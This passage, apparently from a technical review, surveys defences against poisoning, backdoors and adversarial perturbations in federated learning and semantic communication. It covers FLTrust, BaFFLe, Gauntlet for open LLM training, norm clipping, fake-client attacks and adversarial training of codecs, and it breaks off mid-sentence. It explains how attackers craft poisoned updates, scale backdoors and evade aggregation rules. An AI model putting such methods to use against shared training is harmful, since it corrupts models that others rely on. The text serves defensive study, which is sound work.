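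In the experiments, 50 clients took part in each round. The server formed 10 sub-models and sent each to three clients for testing. One complaint halved a sub-model's weight in the average, and two excluded the sub-model. The network was 3.67 megabytes, so the 30 extra downloads came to 110 megabytes. An ordinary round sends the network to 50 clients and collects 50 updates of the same size, so the testing added about 30% to the traffic.

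But the evaluators may be lying. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a poisoned sub-model will almost never go to three malicious evaluators. If 40% of clients are malicious, however, about 35% of randomly chosen trios would have a malicious majority, which could reject honest sub-models as well as accept poisoned ones.

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) tests only the combined model. A random set of clients compares the model's errors, class by class, with those of recent models and votes on whether to accept it. If they reject it, the server goes back to the previous model. Nobody needs to see an individual update, so this works with secure aggregation, unlike FLTrust, in which the server has to compare every client's update with its own. *BaFFLe* reports detecting up to 100% of backdoor attacks with fewer than 5% false alarms. Kabir and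 colleagues object that if an attacker poisoned every round, every round would be rejected and training would stop.

Their own system, FLShield, returns to testing blends of several updates. Each validator reports how a blend changes the loss on each class separately, because an overall loss from a validator with mostly cat pictures would mainly reflect performance on cats. The server discards outlying reports and keeps the updates that went into the better half of the blends. The class-by-class reports were comparable across validators, since those with different dominant classes disagreed hardly more than those with the same one (average distances of 0.0128 and 0.0126).

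FLShield and BaFFLe both assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious. Testing on clients' data therefore gives up the main advantage of trusted data, which is not needing an honest majority, in exchange for test data that resemble what the clients have.

### A semantic encoder and decoder under attack

Pan and colleagues apply the idea to a semantic encoder and decoder for vehicles, with the server holding the data. Before training, the regional control centre builds an evaluation set from internet images, the output of an image generator, or both. In each round, it applies each vehicle's update to a copy of the shared model, runs the evaluation images through the resulting encoder and decoder, and compares the output with the originals.

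The score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images by brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 if they are identical. The control centre clusters the vehicles' scores, excludes the updates that the clustering marks as poisoned, and averages the rest, weighted by score. SSIM suits an image codec because it measures how closely the reconstructed image matches the original, whereas FLTrust's cosine similarity would be harder to interpret.

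The experiments trained a variational autoencoder, a standard encoder-decoder network, for 20 rounds. Ten vehicles shared the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, and 20 shared Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. The table gives the average SSIM for different proportions of malicious vehicles.

| Images | Method and attack | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain averaging, untargeted | 0.564 | 0.212 | 0.117 |
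| MNIST | Plain averaging, targeted | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.758 |
| MNIST | Defence, either attack | 0.819 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain averaging, untargeted | 0.630 | 0.423 | 0.289 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain averaging, targeted | 0.787 | 0.770 | 0.752 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Defence, either attack | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.787 |

With five of the ten vehicles sending untargeted poisoned updates, plain averaging gave an SSIM of 0.117, so the digits were practically destroyed. The defended codec stayed at 0.813. A rule that relies on an honest majority cannot guarantee this when half the vehicles are attackers. The defended scores are the same to three decimals under both attacks, as expected if the clustering removed every attacker and the only loss came from having fewer honest vehicles.

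This is good evidence that the method can stop crude attacks on a codec, but the codec test compares it only with plain averaging, which nobody proposes as a defence against large poisoned updates. A median might have done nearly as well at 10% or 30%. Pan and colleagues argue that scoring actual performance suits varied data better than similarity-based defences such as FLTrust, but they don't test FLTrust. They do test Krum, but in a separate experiment on traffic-sign recognition, where it performed worse than a different mechanism based on auditing vehicles' work.

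The images, digits and clothes on a plain background, are also far simpler than a street at night, and an evaluation set for them is easy to find. The results for targeted attacks are hard to interpret because such an attack damages a particular category, but the table averages over all of them. Plain averaging's 0.758 could therefore include one category that the codec renders very badly.

Pan and colleagues also report that semantic communication cut transmission overhead about 19.6-fold for 10,000 video frames, compared with sending the raw data. Conventional compression would already save much of that. The figure describes the codec in use and would be the same for a codec trained without any defence, so it doesn't measure the defence's effect on bandwidth or accuracy.

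### Skewed, synthetic and outdated data

These tests depend on the trusted data resembling the clients' data. Pan and colleagues state this requirement, but the control centre cannot check it directly because the images stay on the vehicles. Kabir and colleagues doubt that a server can meet it in privacy-sensitive applications.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of skewed root data by training on CIFAR-10 with a growing share of the root dataset drawn from a single class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a share of 10% is unbiased.

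| Share of root data from one class | Error with no attack | Error under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

A skew of up to 40% does modest harm. A skew of 60% is probably the most dangerous, because an operator testing without attackers would see an error only three points higher than normal, and the problem would show only under attack. At 80%, the defence ruins training even without an attack, and the model does no better than guessing. This is probably because the server's update mostly teaches the model to recognise the favoured class, so updates from honest clients with other classes seem to point the wrong way and lose their influence.

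A codec has no classes, but an unbalanced mix of scenes could cause the same problem. Suppose the evaluation set contains only daytime streets, and a vehicle that drives at night sends an update that improves dark images but slightly blurs bright ones. The update's SSIM score falls, and the clustering may group it with the attackers' updates, in which case the server would exclude a vehicle whose data the shared model lacks.

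Synthetic data could make this worse, because image generators produce the kinds of scene they have learned, and rare ones (an overturned lorry, a flooded underpass) are the hardest to generate well. Pan and colleagues suggest using generators when there is too little public data, but they don't test this. They also suggest collecting images from the internet. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker may have planted some of those images and that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, so having employees gather the images is safer.

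Neither group tests outdated root data either. It would probably act like skewed data, with updates about new road signs or the first snow scoring poorly against images from last summer. If 100 images are enough, a server can replace its root dataset every month with little effort, provided someone notices that conditions have changed.

Testing on clean trusted data can also miss a carefully made backdoor, because the data don't contain the trigger that activates it. Zhao and colleagues reply that an attacker usually has to scale up a backdoor update many times over for it to survive averaging, which lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is true of a lone attacker, but a large group could spread the backdoor over many smaller updates.

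Some researchers prefer not to use trusted data. *GShield* (2025), for instance, learns how similar updates normally are and flags departures from that pattern, which brings back the difficulty of judging updates by their appearance.

### The server's workload

Neither FLTrust nor the vehicular defence makes clients send extra data, but both add computation on the server. FLTrust adds little. The server trains on a small dataset once per round, however many clients there are, and then needs two or three operations per weight per client to compute the cosines.

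Scoring each update on images takes more computation, because the server must run the whole evaluation set through a separate model for every client. For the layer of 8.4 million weights, 100 clients and 1,000 evaluation images, that takes about 840 billion multiplications per round, ten times the computation of Krum. A modern graphics processor can do this in about a second or less. A roadside unit with modest hardware might be too slow for a larger codec, though it would also serve fewer vehicles.

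### Open training runs

The largest real use of this approach comes from language models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system for training a model with strangers over the internet. Anyone may join, and participants earn cryptocurrency for useful updates, so they have an obvious motive to cheat. A validator scores participant $p$ by how much its update $\Delta_p$ lowers the loss $L$ on a sample of data $D$:

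$$\text{LossScore}_p=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta_p,D),$$

where $\theta$ is the current model and $\beta$ a small step size. A positive score means that the update helped.

Scoring every participant in every round would take too long, so in the first run the validator scored five random participants per round. The raw scores varied a lot from round to round, but the ranking of participants was fairly stable, and the validator turned that ranking into a running rating like those used in multiplayer games. The 15 participants with the best overall scores contributed to each update.

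Gauntlet also checks for participants who copy someone else's update. Each participant gets its own portion of the training data, and the validator tests whether its update helps more on that portion than on random text. A copied update lacks this advantage. With these checks, the system trained a model of 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds that performed about as well on standard tests as one trained conventionally.

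*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger run, in which at least 70 different participants trained a model with 72 billion weights. On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round and the server-side checks admitted 16.9 of them, under a cap of 20. The finished model was broadly comparable with Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta had trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so scoring by loss can work with very heavy compression.

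These runs show that the method works at scale with unvetted participants and real money at stake. They are weaker evidence of how it handles attacks, since nobody knows how many participants were malicious and neither run included a controlled attack. Lidin and colleagues concede that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour and that a participant can do damage before its rating falls. In addition to using the loss score, they therefore scale all updates to the same length before averaging them.

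The language-model training runs also avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is matching the validator's data to the participants' data, because the organisers hand out the training text themselves. A control centre cannot choose what vehicles see. Ratings would also be harder to build, because a car that passes a roadside unit only once has no track record to rate.

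## Plain averaging with simple limits

Robust aggregation can exclude honest clients with unusual data, and trusted test images are hard to match to what the clients see. Some researchers think most systems need neither. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), the best-known case for this view, argues that an attacker can realistically control only a tiny share of the clients, so the server can keep the plain average and add a simple limit or two. Other researchers defend the average because a robust rule may do more harm than the attack when attackers can corrupt only the labels of their training data and honest clients' data differ strongly.

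### Capping the length of an update

The usual limit is norm clipping. The server sets a maximum length $\tau$ and shortens any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

$$\tilde\nabla_i=\nabla_i\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\nabla_i\rVert}\Big).$$

It then averages as usual. In the earlier example with ten clients, nine reported a change of 0.01 and the tenth reported −1, which gave an average of −0.091. With a cap of 0.02, the tenth report counts as −0.02 and the average is 0.007. The weight moves in the right direction, by 70% of the change the honest clients reported, and a report of −100 would have the same effect as −1.

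The cap limits each attacker's influence, but their combined influence grows with their number. Four attackers among the ten would bring the average to −0.002. In a real model, a smaller share can be enough to stall training, because honest updates partly cancel each other. Suppose the cap is 1 and every honest update has length 1, but their directions differ so much that their average has length 0.2. Attackers who all send updates of length 1 in the direction opposite to that average stall training once they make up a sixth of the clients. If they are one client in a thousand, they shorten each step by about 0.6%.

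Clipping uses no extra bandwidth and adds little computation to the averaging. It excludes nobody, so the client that has only sketches still contributes. However, the server has to know the length of each update. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server, so clients would have to prove that theirs are short enough.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise papers on attacks for assuming that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and papers on defences for assuming up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, which learns to predict the next word by federated learning, had about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

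They sort attackers by what they can alter, whether they see the model, and whether they can adapt during training. Of the eight combinations, they consider two practical:

- A data poisoner corrupts the data on some devices before training starts and never sees the model. The realistic share is up to 0.1% of clients.
- A model poisoner breaks into devices, reads the model whenever the server selects one of them, and sends any update it likes. The realistic share is up to 0.01%.

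These percentages are informed guesses from surveys and discussions among specialists, based on what an attack would cost. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. At the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap phone, these would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with such a network could make money more directly from advertising fraud or stolen bank logins. An insider who could reach a tenth of all clients would probably also control the server, and then no aggregation rule would help.

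### Results on simulated phones

The experiments simulated 34,000 clients with handwritten characters (the FEMNIST dataset), 1,000 with CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 with shopping records (Purchase). The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round, for 500 to 1,000 rounds. The data poisoners flipped labels and padded their datasets with noisy copies, because more wrong labels produce an update of greater magnitude. The model poisoners trained the model to make more errors, then scaled the update to do as much damage as the server's rule allowed. Plain averaging accepts any update, so against it they could multiply theirs by a number like $10^{20}$.

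With plain averaging, when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase. When 0.01% of clients poisoned their model updates instead, it fell to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on Purchase. For FEMNIST, the paper gives the loss from model poisoning as 2 points in one place and 10 in another. Clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss to about a point or less, and in most settings this held even with 1% malicious clients.

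In one test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% model poisoners, clipping lost up to 5 points of accuracy, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none. But clipping needs far less computation on a large server. With 5,000 clients in a round and the encoder layer of 8.4 million weights, Krum's comparisons take about 210 trillion operations, while measuring every update's length takes some 42 billion. Data poisoning needs even less of a defence, as limiting how many examples each client may train on made it almost harmless.

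Shejwalkar and colleagues' further conclusion, that plain averaging with no limits at all is "highly robust", is harder to accept. Their reason is that most rounds include no attacker. But in the CIFAR-10 test the server made 25,000 selections, so at a share of 0.01% an attacker would be selected two or three times per run. They themselves observe that a single appearance stops a plainly averaged model from learning anything further. Their accuracy figures are for the best round of each run, so a model that was good until round 600 and useless afterwards would still score well. An operator who keeps old versions could return to a good one, but only after noticing the damage. Clipping does not depend on attackers being absent, since two or three updates of limited length hardly change the model.

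### Later tests and fake clients

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, repeated the test on a larger scale with questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. Its roughly 300,000 users served as clients, 50 per round. With 20% malicious clients the attack badly damaged the plainly averaged model, but that share would mean controlling 60,000 devices. At low shares it had no effect. (The paper sets the threshold at 5% in one sentence and 2% in another.)

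This supports the earlier result. With attackers at 2%, an average round includes one, so their absence can't explain why the model survived. However, the two papers share two authors, and the server used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent ones, which may have acted as an additional limit.

The strongest objection concerns the cost of an attack. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, point out that an attacker doesn't have to break into anyone's phone. Free software can imitate many Android devices on one computer, and each can join the training as a new client. These fake clients have no data, but they don't need any. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random weights, and in every round $t$ each fake client sends

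$$g=\lambda\,(w'-w^t),$$

where $w^t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ a large number. This always pulls towards the same useless model, whereas random noise would partly cancel from round to round. With 10% fake clients, the attack cut accuracy on Purchase by 32% even though the server used the trimmed mean. Cao and Gong report that clipping did not prevent serious damage either, which makes sense, because a cap shortens the pull without changing its direction. Limiting the combined update instead of each client's doesn't solve the problem. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) tried normalising the total update against a similar attack and found that it helped little.

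Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake accounts out, and say that a company that can't do so should fix this before it uses federated learning. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept this assumption for some systems but not others. Gboard and Apple's Siri have good protection against fake clients, so an attacker has to compromise real devices and gets less than 1% of them. Apps built on other companies' software may be open to many more fakes, above 10% of clients. An attacker can also rent hijacked cameras and routers, and use data from a few real devices to make the fake ones more convincing. The realistic share of attackers therefore depends mostly on how the operator checks who may join.

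### Attackers who can only change labels

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) defend the plain average even when there are many attackers. The attackers they consider can mislabel any part of their own data but otherwise run the standard software. For example, an office worker might mark spam as legitimate mail to spoil a shared filter.

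The theorem makes some routine assumptions: the loss has a minimum value, its gradient changes smoothly, and random sampling adds only limited noise. The other two assumptions concern distances from the honest clients' average gradient $\nabla f$:

$$\max_{\text{honest }w}\lVert\nabla f_w-\nabla f\rVert\le\xi,\qquad \max_{\text{poisoned }w}\lVert\nabla\tilde f_w-\nabla f\rVert\le A.$$

The number $\xi$ measures how much honest clients differ, and $A$ measures how far a poisoned client can stray. For a Byzantine client, $A$ has no limit.

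A false label has a limited effect because the label enters the gradient only as a 0 or a 1. In softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer, an image $a$ contributes $(p_k-y_k)\,a$ to the gradient for class $k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives that class and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. With the correct label, the multipliers $p_k-y_k$ are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the attacker labels the image as the third class, they become 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Two of them have moved by 1, which is the most any false label can move them. For $K$ classes, Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt K$ times the greatest length of any client's average image. They do not prove a bound for neural networks, but $A$ stayed bounded when they measured it during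 training.

If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, plain averaging leaves an error of order $\delta^2A^2$ after long training. A robust rule leaves an error of order $\rho^2\xi^2$, where $\rho$ plays much the same role as the square root of $\kappa$. The robust rule's error therefore grows with the differences between honest clients, even if the attackers do little. In the extreme case, where each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$ can be. The average's error is then of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, and the paper calls the mean "order-optimal" because no method that treats all clients alike can improve on that error by more than a constant factor.

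The trimmed mean's bound in this case is $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. Ignoring constants, this is 25 times the average's bound when 40% of clients are poisoned, but only about 1.6 times when 10% are. The second difference is too small to rank the two methods, because the constants are unknown. The average therefore has a clear theoretical advantage only when many clients are poisoned.

Clipping extends part of the argument to attackers who send arbitrary updates. If $\tau$ is at least as large as the norm of every honest update, clipping doesn't change honest updates and keeps any malicious update within $\tau+\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ of the honest average, so $A$ is finite again.

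The theorem fits some semantic models better than others. If a system sends handwritten digits and checks them with a classifier, an attacker can falsify the labels. A DeepJSCC codec learns to reproduce the image it receives, so it has no labels to falsify. If an attacker can only feed it bad images, a similar bound probably applies because pixel values lie in a fixed range, but the proof does not cover this case.

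### Ten clients, one of them lying

In the experiments, ten clients trained small networks, and one of them relabelled each digit $b$ as $9-b$. The table gives a two-layer network's accuracy on handwritten digits. The parameter $\beta$ sets how evenly the digits are spread over the clients. At $\beta = 5$ the clients have similar data, and at $\beta = 0.01$ most hold little more than one digit. FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average, and LFighter groups the updates into clusters and discards the cluster that looks poisoned.

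| β | Labels flipped by the tenth client | Plain mean | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

The choice of rule hardly matters when clients have similar data, but the average does better when their data are extremely different, as the theorem predicts. It does better because the trimmed mean discards honest clients' values, which had already lowered its accuracy by 14 points with no attacker present. The attack itself did more damage to the average, lowering its accuracy by 9.5 points compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean. A model that misread one of the ten digits would also lose about 9.5 points, and that loss is unavoidable if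 the only client with that digit misreports it.

At the intermediate setting, $\beta=0.1$, FABA and LFighter beat the average by 11 points. So "sufficiently heterogeneous" is a demanding condition, and it is hard to check on a server without access to its clients' data.

Label flipping does more damage when the attacker chooses the labels carefully. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the attacker see the model and its gradients and pick, in each round, the labels whose change most hinders training. Changing 5% of the labels noticeably reduced accuracy, and random flips did less harm. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that it is small. The result doesn't favour the usual robust rules either, because the attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, where it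 was nearly as effective as the A Little Is Enough attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues would call this attacker unrealistic, because someone who can watch the model from inside a device could simply send false updates. Label flipping is weaker without this knowledge of the model, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites evidence that averaging can dilute it until it has little effect.

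### Backdoors need little influence

The results in *Back to the Drawing Board* all concern attacks on general accuracy. Backdoors are different because honest clients have few or no inputs that contain the trigger, so their updates do little to undo the damage. The paper's appendix lists earlier work in which a single attacker made a plainly averaged model misclassify a chosen image every time, and label flipping planted a backdoor despite strong defences.

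Damage to a single category can be just as hard to detect. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) cites an experiment on Fashion-MNIST in which 4% of clients flipped labels and the model's recognition of the targeted class fell by 10%. Because the dataset has ten classes, overall accuracy would fall by only about one point.

Clipping shrinks the oversized update that a lone attacker needs for a backdoor, but it is less effective against a group. *SparseFed* (2021) tested clipping against colluding attackers and found that it stopped working as the experiment grew, even though the percentage of attackers stayed the same.

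### A cluster of ten vehicles

The argument that relies on attackers being a tiny percentage of clients does not apply to small groups. Among ten vehicles, one attacker is 10% of the clients, a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates. The server would also use all ten vehicles in every round, so every round would include the attacker.

The small groups they discuss consist of up to 100 organisations, such as banks and hospitals. In their tests with 50 of these, corrupted data had no effect even on the plain average. They did not test false updates, on the grounds that an attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout the training, or a member would have to break its contract. That assumption is reasonable for ten network operators that know and can sue each other, but much less so for passing cars, whose owners have signed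 no contract and have physical access to the car's computer.

Clipping is therefore a sensible choice when many thousands of vehicles train a model together and the operator verifies each one, picks participants at random and is mainly concerned with general accuracy. Plain averaging without clipping makes sense only where clients cannot tamper with the software, such as when the manufacturer locks it and the remaining danger is bad labels. For ten unvetted cars at a roadside unit, the server needs a stronger defence. Krum could tolerate up to three attackers among the ten, and Bulyan only one. If attackers made up more than half the group, the server would have to rely on trusted data.

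## Adversarial training of semantic encoders and decoders

The defences described so far protect training but cannot stop attacks on the finished model, such as the crafted images that misled the digit system of Sagduyu and colleagues. Meng and colleagues divide the life of a semantic model into training, transfer to the devices, and transmission, and they place poisoning in the first stage and adversarial attacks in the last. A rule for combining updates has no effect during transmission, because the server has already finished combining them.

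Adversarial training prepares the model for these attacks. During training, an algorithm alters each sample to cause errors in the current version of the model, and the model learns to give the right output anyway. The method changes only the weights, so the finished model runs as fast as before and sends codes of the same length. However, training is slower, and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

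### Training on the worst case

The standard way to write this down is a min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta s_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(s_i+\Delta s_i),\,z_i\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is one of $I$ training images, $z_i$ is the correct output (a label, or the original image for a codec), $f_\theta$ is the whole chain from encoder to decoder, and $\mathcal L$ measures the error. The inner maximisation selects the change $\Delta s_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the error most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case error. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

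The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes how the error changes with each pixel and shifts every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\Delta s=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\mathcal L(f_\theta(s),z)\big).$$

If three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −2 and 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, FGSM shifts them by 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, and the error rises by about 0.01 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1) = 0.026. Such small changes matter because they add up over thousands of pixels. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image had equally large gradients, FGSM would raise the error about 55 times as much as random shifts of the same size, which mostly cancel out.

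FGSM treats the error as a straight-line function of the pixels, which is accurate only very close to the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$s^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(s^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\mathcal L(f_\theta(s^{(k)}),z)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most $\epsilon$. With $K$ steps, $K\alpha$ has to exceed $\epsilon$, or the attack could not change a pixel by the full $\epsilon$.

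An ordinary training step computes one gradient, for the weights. FGSM adds one for the image, and PGD with five steps adds five, for a total of six. A model that normally trains in three hours could therefore take 18 hours with PGD. The extra gradients take less compute if the attack targets the received signal, because they only pass back through the decoder.

### The masked codebook

In *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combine adversarial training with a design that also shortens the message. They generate adversarial samples with a five-step version of FGSM, which is essentially PGD, and limit each pixel's change to 0.016, or about four of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

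They also perturb the weights during training:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\nu\rVert\le\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert}\ \frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta s_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(s_i+\Delta s_i),z_i\big).$$

The image perturbation $\Delta s_i$ raises the error on one image, while the weight perturbation $\nu$ raises the error on all images at once. Training the model to do well even with slightly wrong weights should discourage solutions that work only for the training samples. Finding $\nu$ takes one more gradient computation per step, for a total of seven.

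For image classification, transmission goes as follows:

1. The sender divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and drops half of them.
2. A transformer network turns each of the remaining 98 patches into a feature vector.
3. The sender compares each feature vector with a codebook of 256 vectors, which the receiver also has, and picks the nearest. It transmits only that vector's index, which takes 8 bits.
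4. The receiver looks up the 98 vectors, and its decoder works out the class from them.

The indices come to 784 bits. The radio scheme carries 4 bits per symbol, so the message takes 196 symbols, which happens to equal the number of patches. The receiver also needs a record of which patches were sent. If this isn't set in advance, a list with one bit per patch would add 49 symbols.

The sender learns the codebook along with the encoder and decoder. Choosing the nearest vector is discontinuous and has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. Two extra loss terms pull the codebook vectors towards the features and the features towards the codebook vectors, since the two could otherwise drift apart.

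The codebook resists attacks by rounding each feature vector to the nearest codebook vector. If a small change to the image doesn't change which codebook vector is nearest, the sender transmits the same index and the change disappears. In a codebook with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, a feature at (1, 0) can move by up to 0.70 in any direction without changing the index. If the second vector were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the safe distance would be only 0.31. Hu and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that pushes the codebook vectors towards right angles with each other. Once a feature crosses the boundary, however, the receiver gets a completely different vector. The rounding also happens after the encoder, so it helps only if the encoder hasn't already amplified the attacker's change, which is one reason to train the encoder adversarially as well.

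Dropping patches removes part of the perturbation along with part of the image. Under a weak attack ($\epsilon=0.008$), accuracy rose with the share of the image that the sender kept, but under a stronger one (0.016), it was highest when the sender kept half. Shortening the message therefore improved robustness to the stronger attack, up to a point. Hu and colleagues make the sender more likely to drop the patches where perturbations usually concentrate. This is awkward because, by their own account, those patches tend to show the object.

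A larger codebook withstood attacks better but requires longer messages. Sixteen vectors were enough for accurate classification, and would need only 4 bits per patch and 98 symbols in total. The larger codebook's robustness is a little surprising, since more vectors usually lie closer together. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the larger codebook representing the images better.

### How much shorter the message is

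Hu and colleagues compare their 196 symbols with 53,760 for a conventional system that uses JPEG compression and an error-correcting code. Their message is about 270 times shorter, but the comparison favours their system because only the JPEG figure is doubled to account for error correction. An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Robust Semantic Communications Against Semantic Noise* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), gives only 20,432 symbols for JPEG, even with the doubling.

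Both figures are also for enlarged images, whose average JPEG file (5,108 bytes) is bigger than an uncompressed CIFAR-10 original (3,072 bytes). Sending the original pixels uncompressed would take 6,144 symbols at the same 4 bits per symbol, still about 31 times as many as the codebook's 196. But those 196 symbols only had to identify one of ten classes, whereas the DeepJSCC codec of Bourtsoulatze and colleagues needs only 256 to reconstruct a whole CIFAR-10 picture. Hu and colleagues needed 490 symbols to reconstruct larger photographs, or 1,960 with smaller patches, which gave better pictures.

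### Results under attack

The table shows classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker computes the perturbation from the attacked model itself or from a different one.

| Attacked model | Perturbation from the same model | From the transformer | From the ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook system | 68.7% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| Transformer | 9.5% | | 75.3% |
| ResNet | 8.2% | 67.2% | |

The first column, where the lead is nearly 60 points, probably compares a defended model with two undefended ones. Hu and colleagues don't describe how they trained the other two, and accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing is typical of undefended models. A fairer test also used adversarial training on a DeepJSCC-style system and the JPEG system. The codebook system still had the highest accuracy, so its design adds to the accuracy gained from adversarial training.

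Rounding can make a model look more robust than it is, because an attack that follows gradients gets stuck where the rounded values jump. If that had happened here, perturbations computed on another model would probably have done more damage than those computed on the codebook system itself. They did less, which suggests that the 68.7% isn't just due to a weak attack.

These tests alter the image before the sender encodes it. Hu and colleagues also built an over-the-air attack, which broadcasts one fixed signal that interferes with most images. The attacker needs a copy of the decoder, a collection of earlier transmissions and the channel's statistics, but not its exact state. This attack did less damage than altering the image, but adversarial training had no obvious effect on it.

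### Sentences with perturbed word vectors

An attacker can't shift a word by 0.016, as there is nothing between "cat" and "car". Peng, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication System for Text*, get around this by perturbing the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that the network uses to represent words. (Theirs is a different group from the one that studied label flipping.) Their perturbation takes a single step along the gradient,

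$$N_A=\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert_2},$$

where the gradient is with respect to the embeddings. FGSM shifts every number by the same amount, but this method shifts them in proportion to their effect. For a gradient of (3, 4) and $\epsilon=0.5$, it gives (0.3, 0.4) and FGSM gives (0.5, 0.5). Like FGSM, it needs one extra gradient per training step.

The R-DeepSC system handles ordinary writing errors separately. A small network estimates how likely each word is to be wrong, and the encoder then gives less weight to the suspect words.

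The tests used about 99,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Peng and colleagues damaged 20% of the words in each sentence by replacing, blanking out or inserting words and changing verb forms. They scored the results by BLEU, which counts the word sequences that the output shares with the correct sentence. A conventional system could hardly score above 80% even over a very clean channel, because it delivered the errors intact. R-DeepSC corrected most of them and scored higher. Adversarial training alone also improved DeepSC, the older system that R-DeepSC extends, but it hardly helped when the channel noise was stronger than the signal, because so much of the sentence was lost.

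Training against perturbed embeddings helps with writing errors, which was not obvious in advance. But the tests include no crafted attacks on the embeddings, so they don't show how well the system withstands the attack it was trained against. The system also shortened "Emma Bonino" to "Bonino" in one corrected sentence. Peng and colleagues consider this harmless, and it probably is in that sentence, but it would not be in a message about two people with the same surname.

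### Interference aimed at the receiver

Nan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, train against attacks on the radio signal. A remote attacker can reach the signal more easily than they can reach the sender's camera, but doesn't know which image is being sent. Their attack, SemAdv, therefore uses a small network that turns a random number into an interfering waveform. The attacker trains this network in advance to make the receiver misread one chosen class, such as birds, without affecting the others.

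SemAdv cut accuracy on the chosen class by 17 points on handwritten digits, 18 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy on the other classes fell by less than 10 points. Nan and colleagues call the attack imperceptible because the reconstructed pictures hardly changed. However, a receiver that measured its interference level might well detect the attack, because the waveform had 40% of the power of the legitimate signal, four times as much as the ordinary channel noise.

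Their defence, SemMixed, has three parts:

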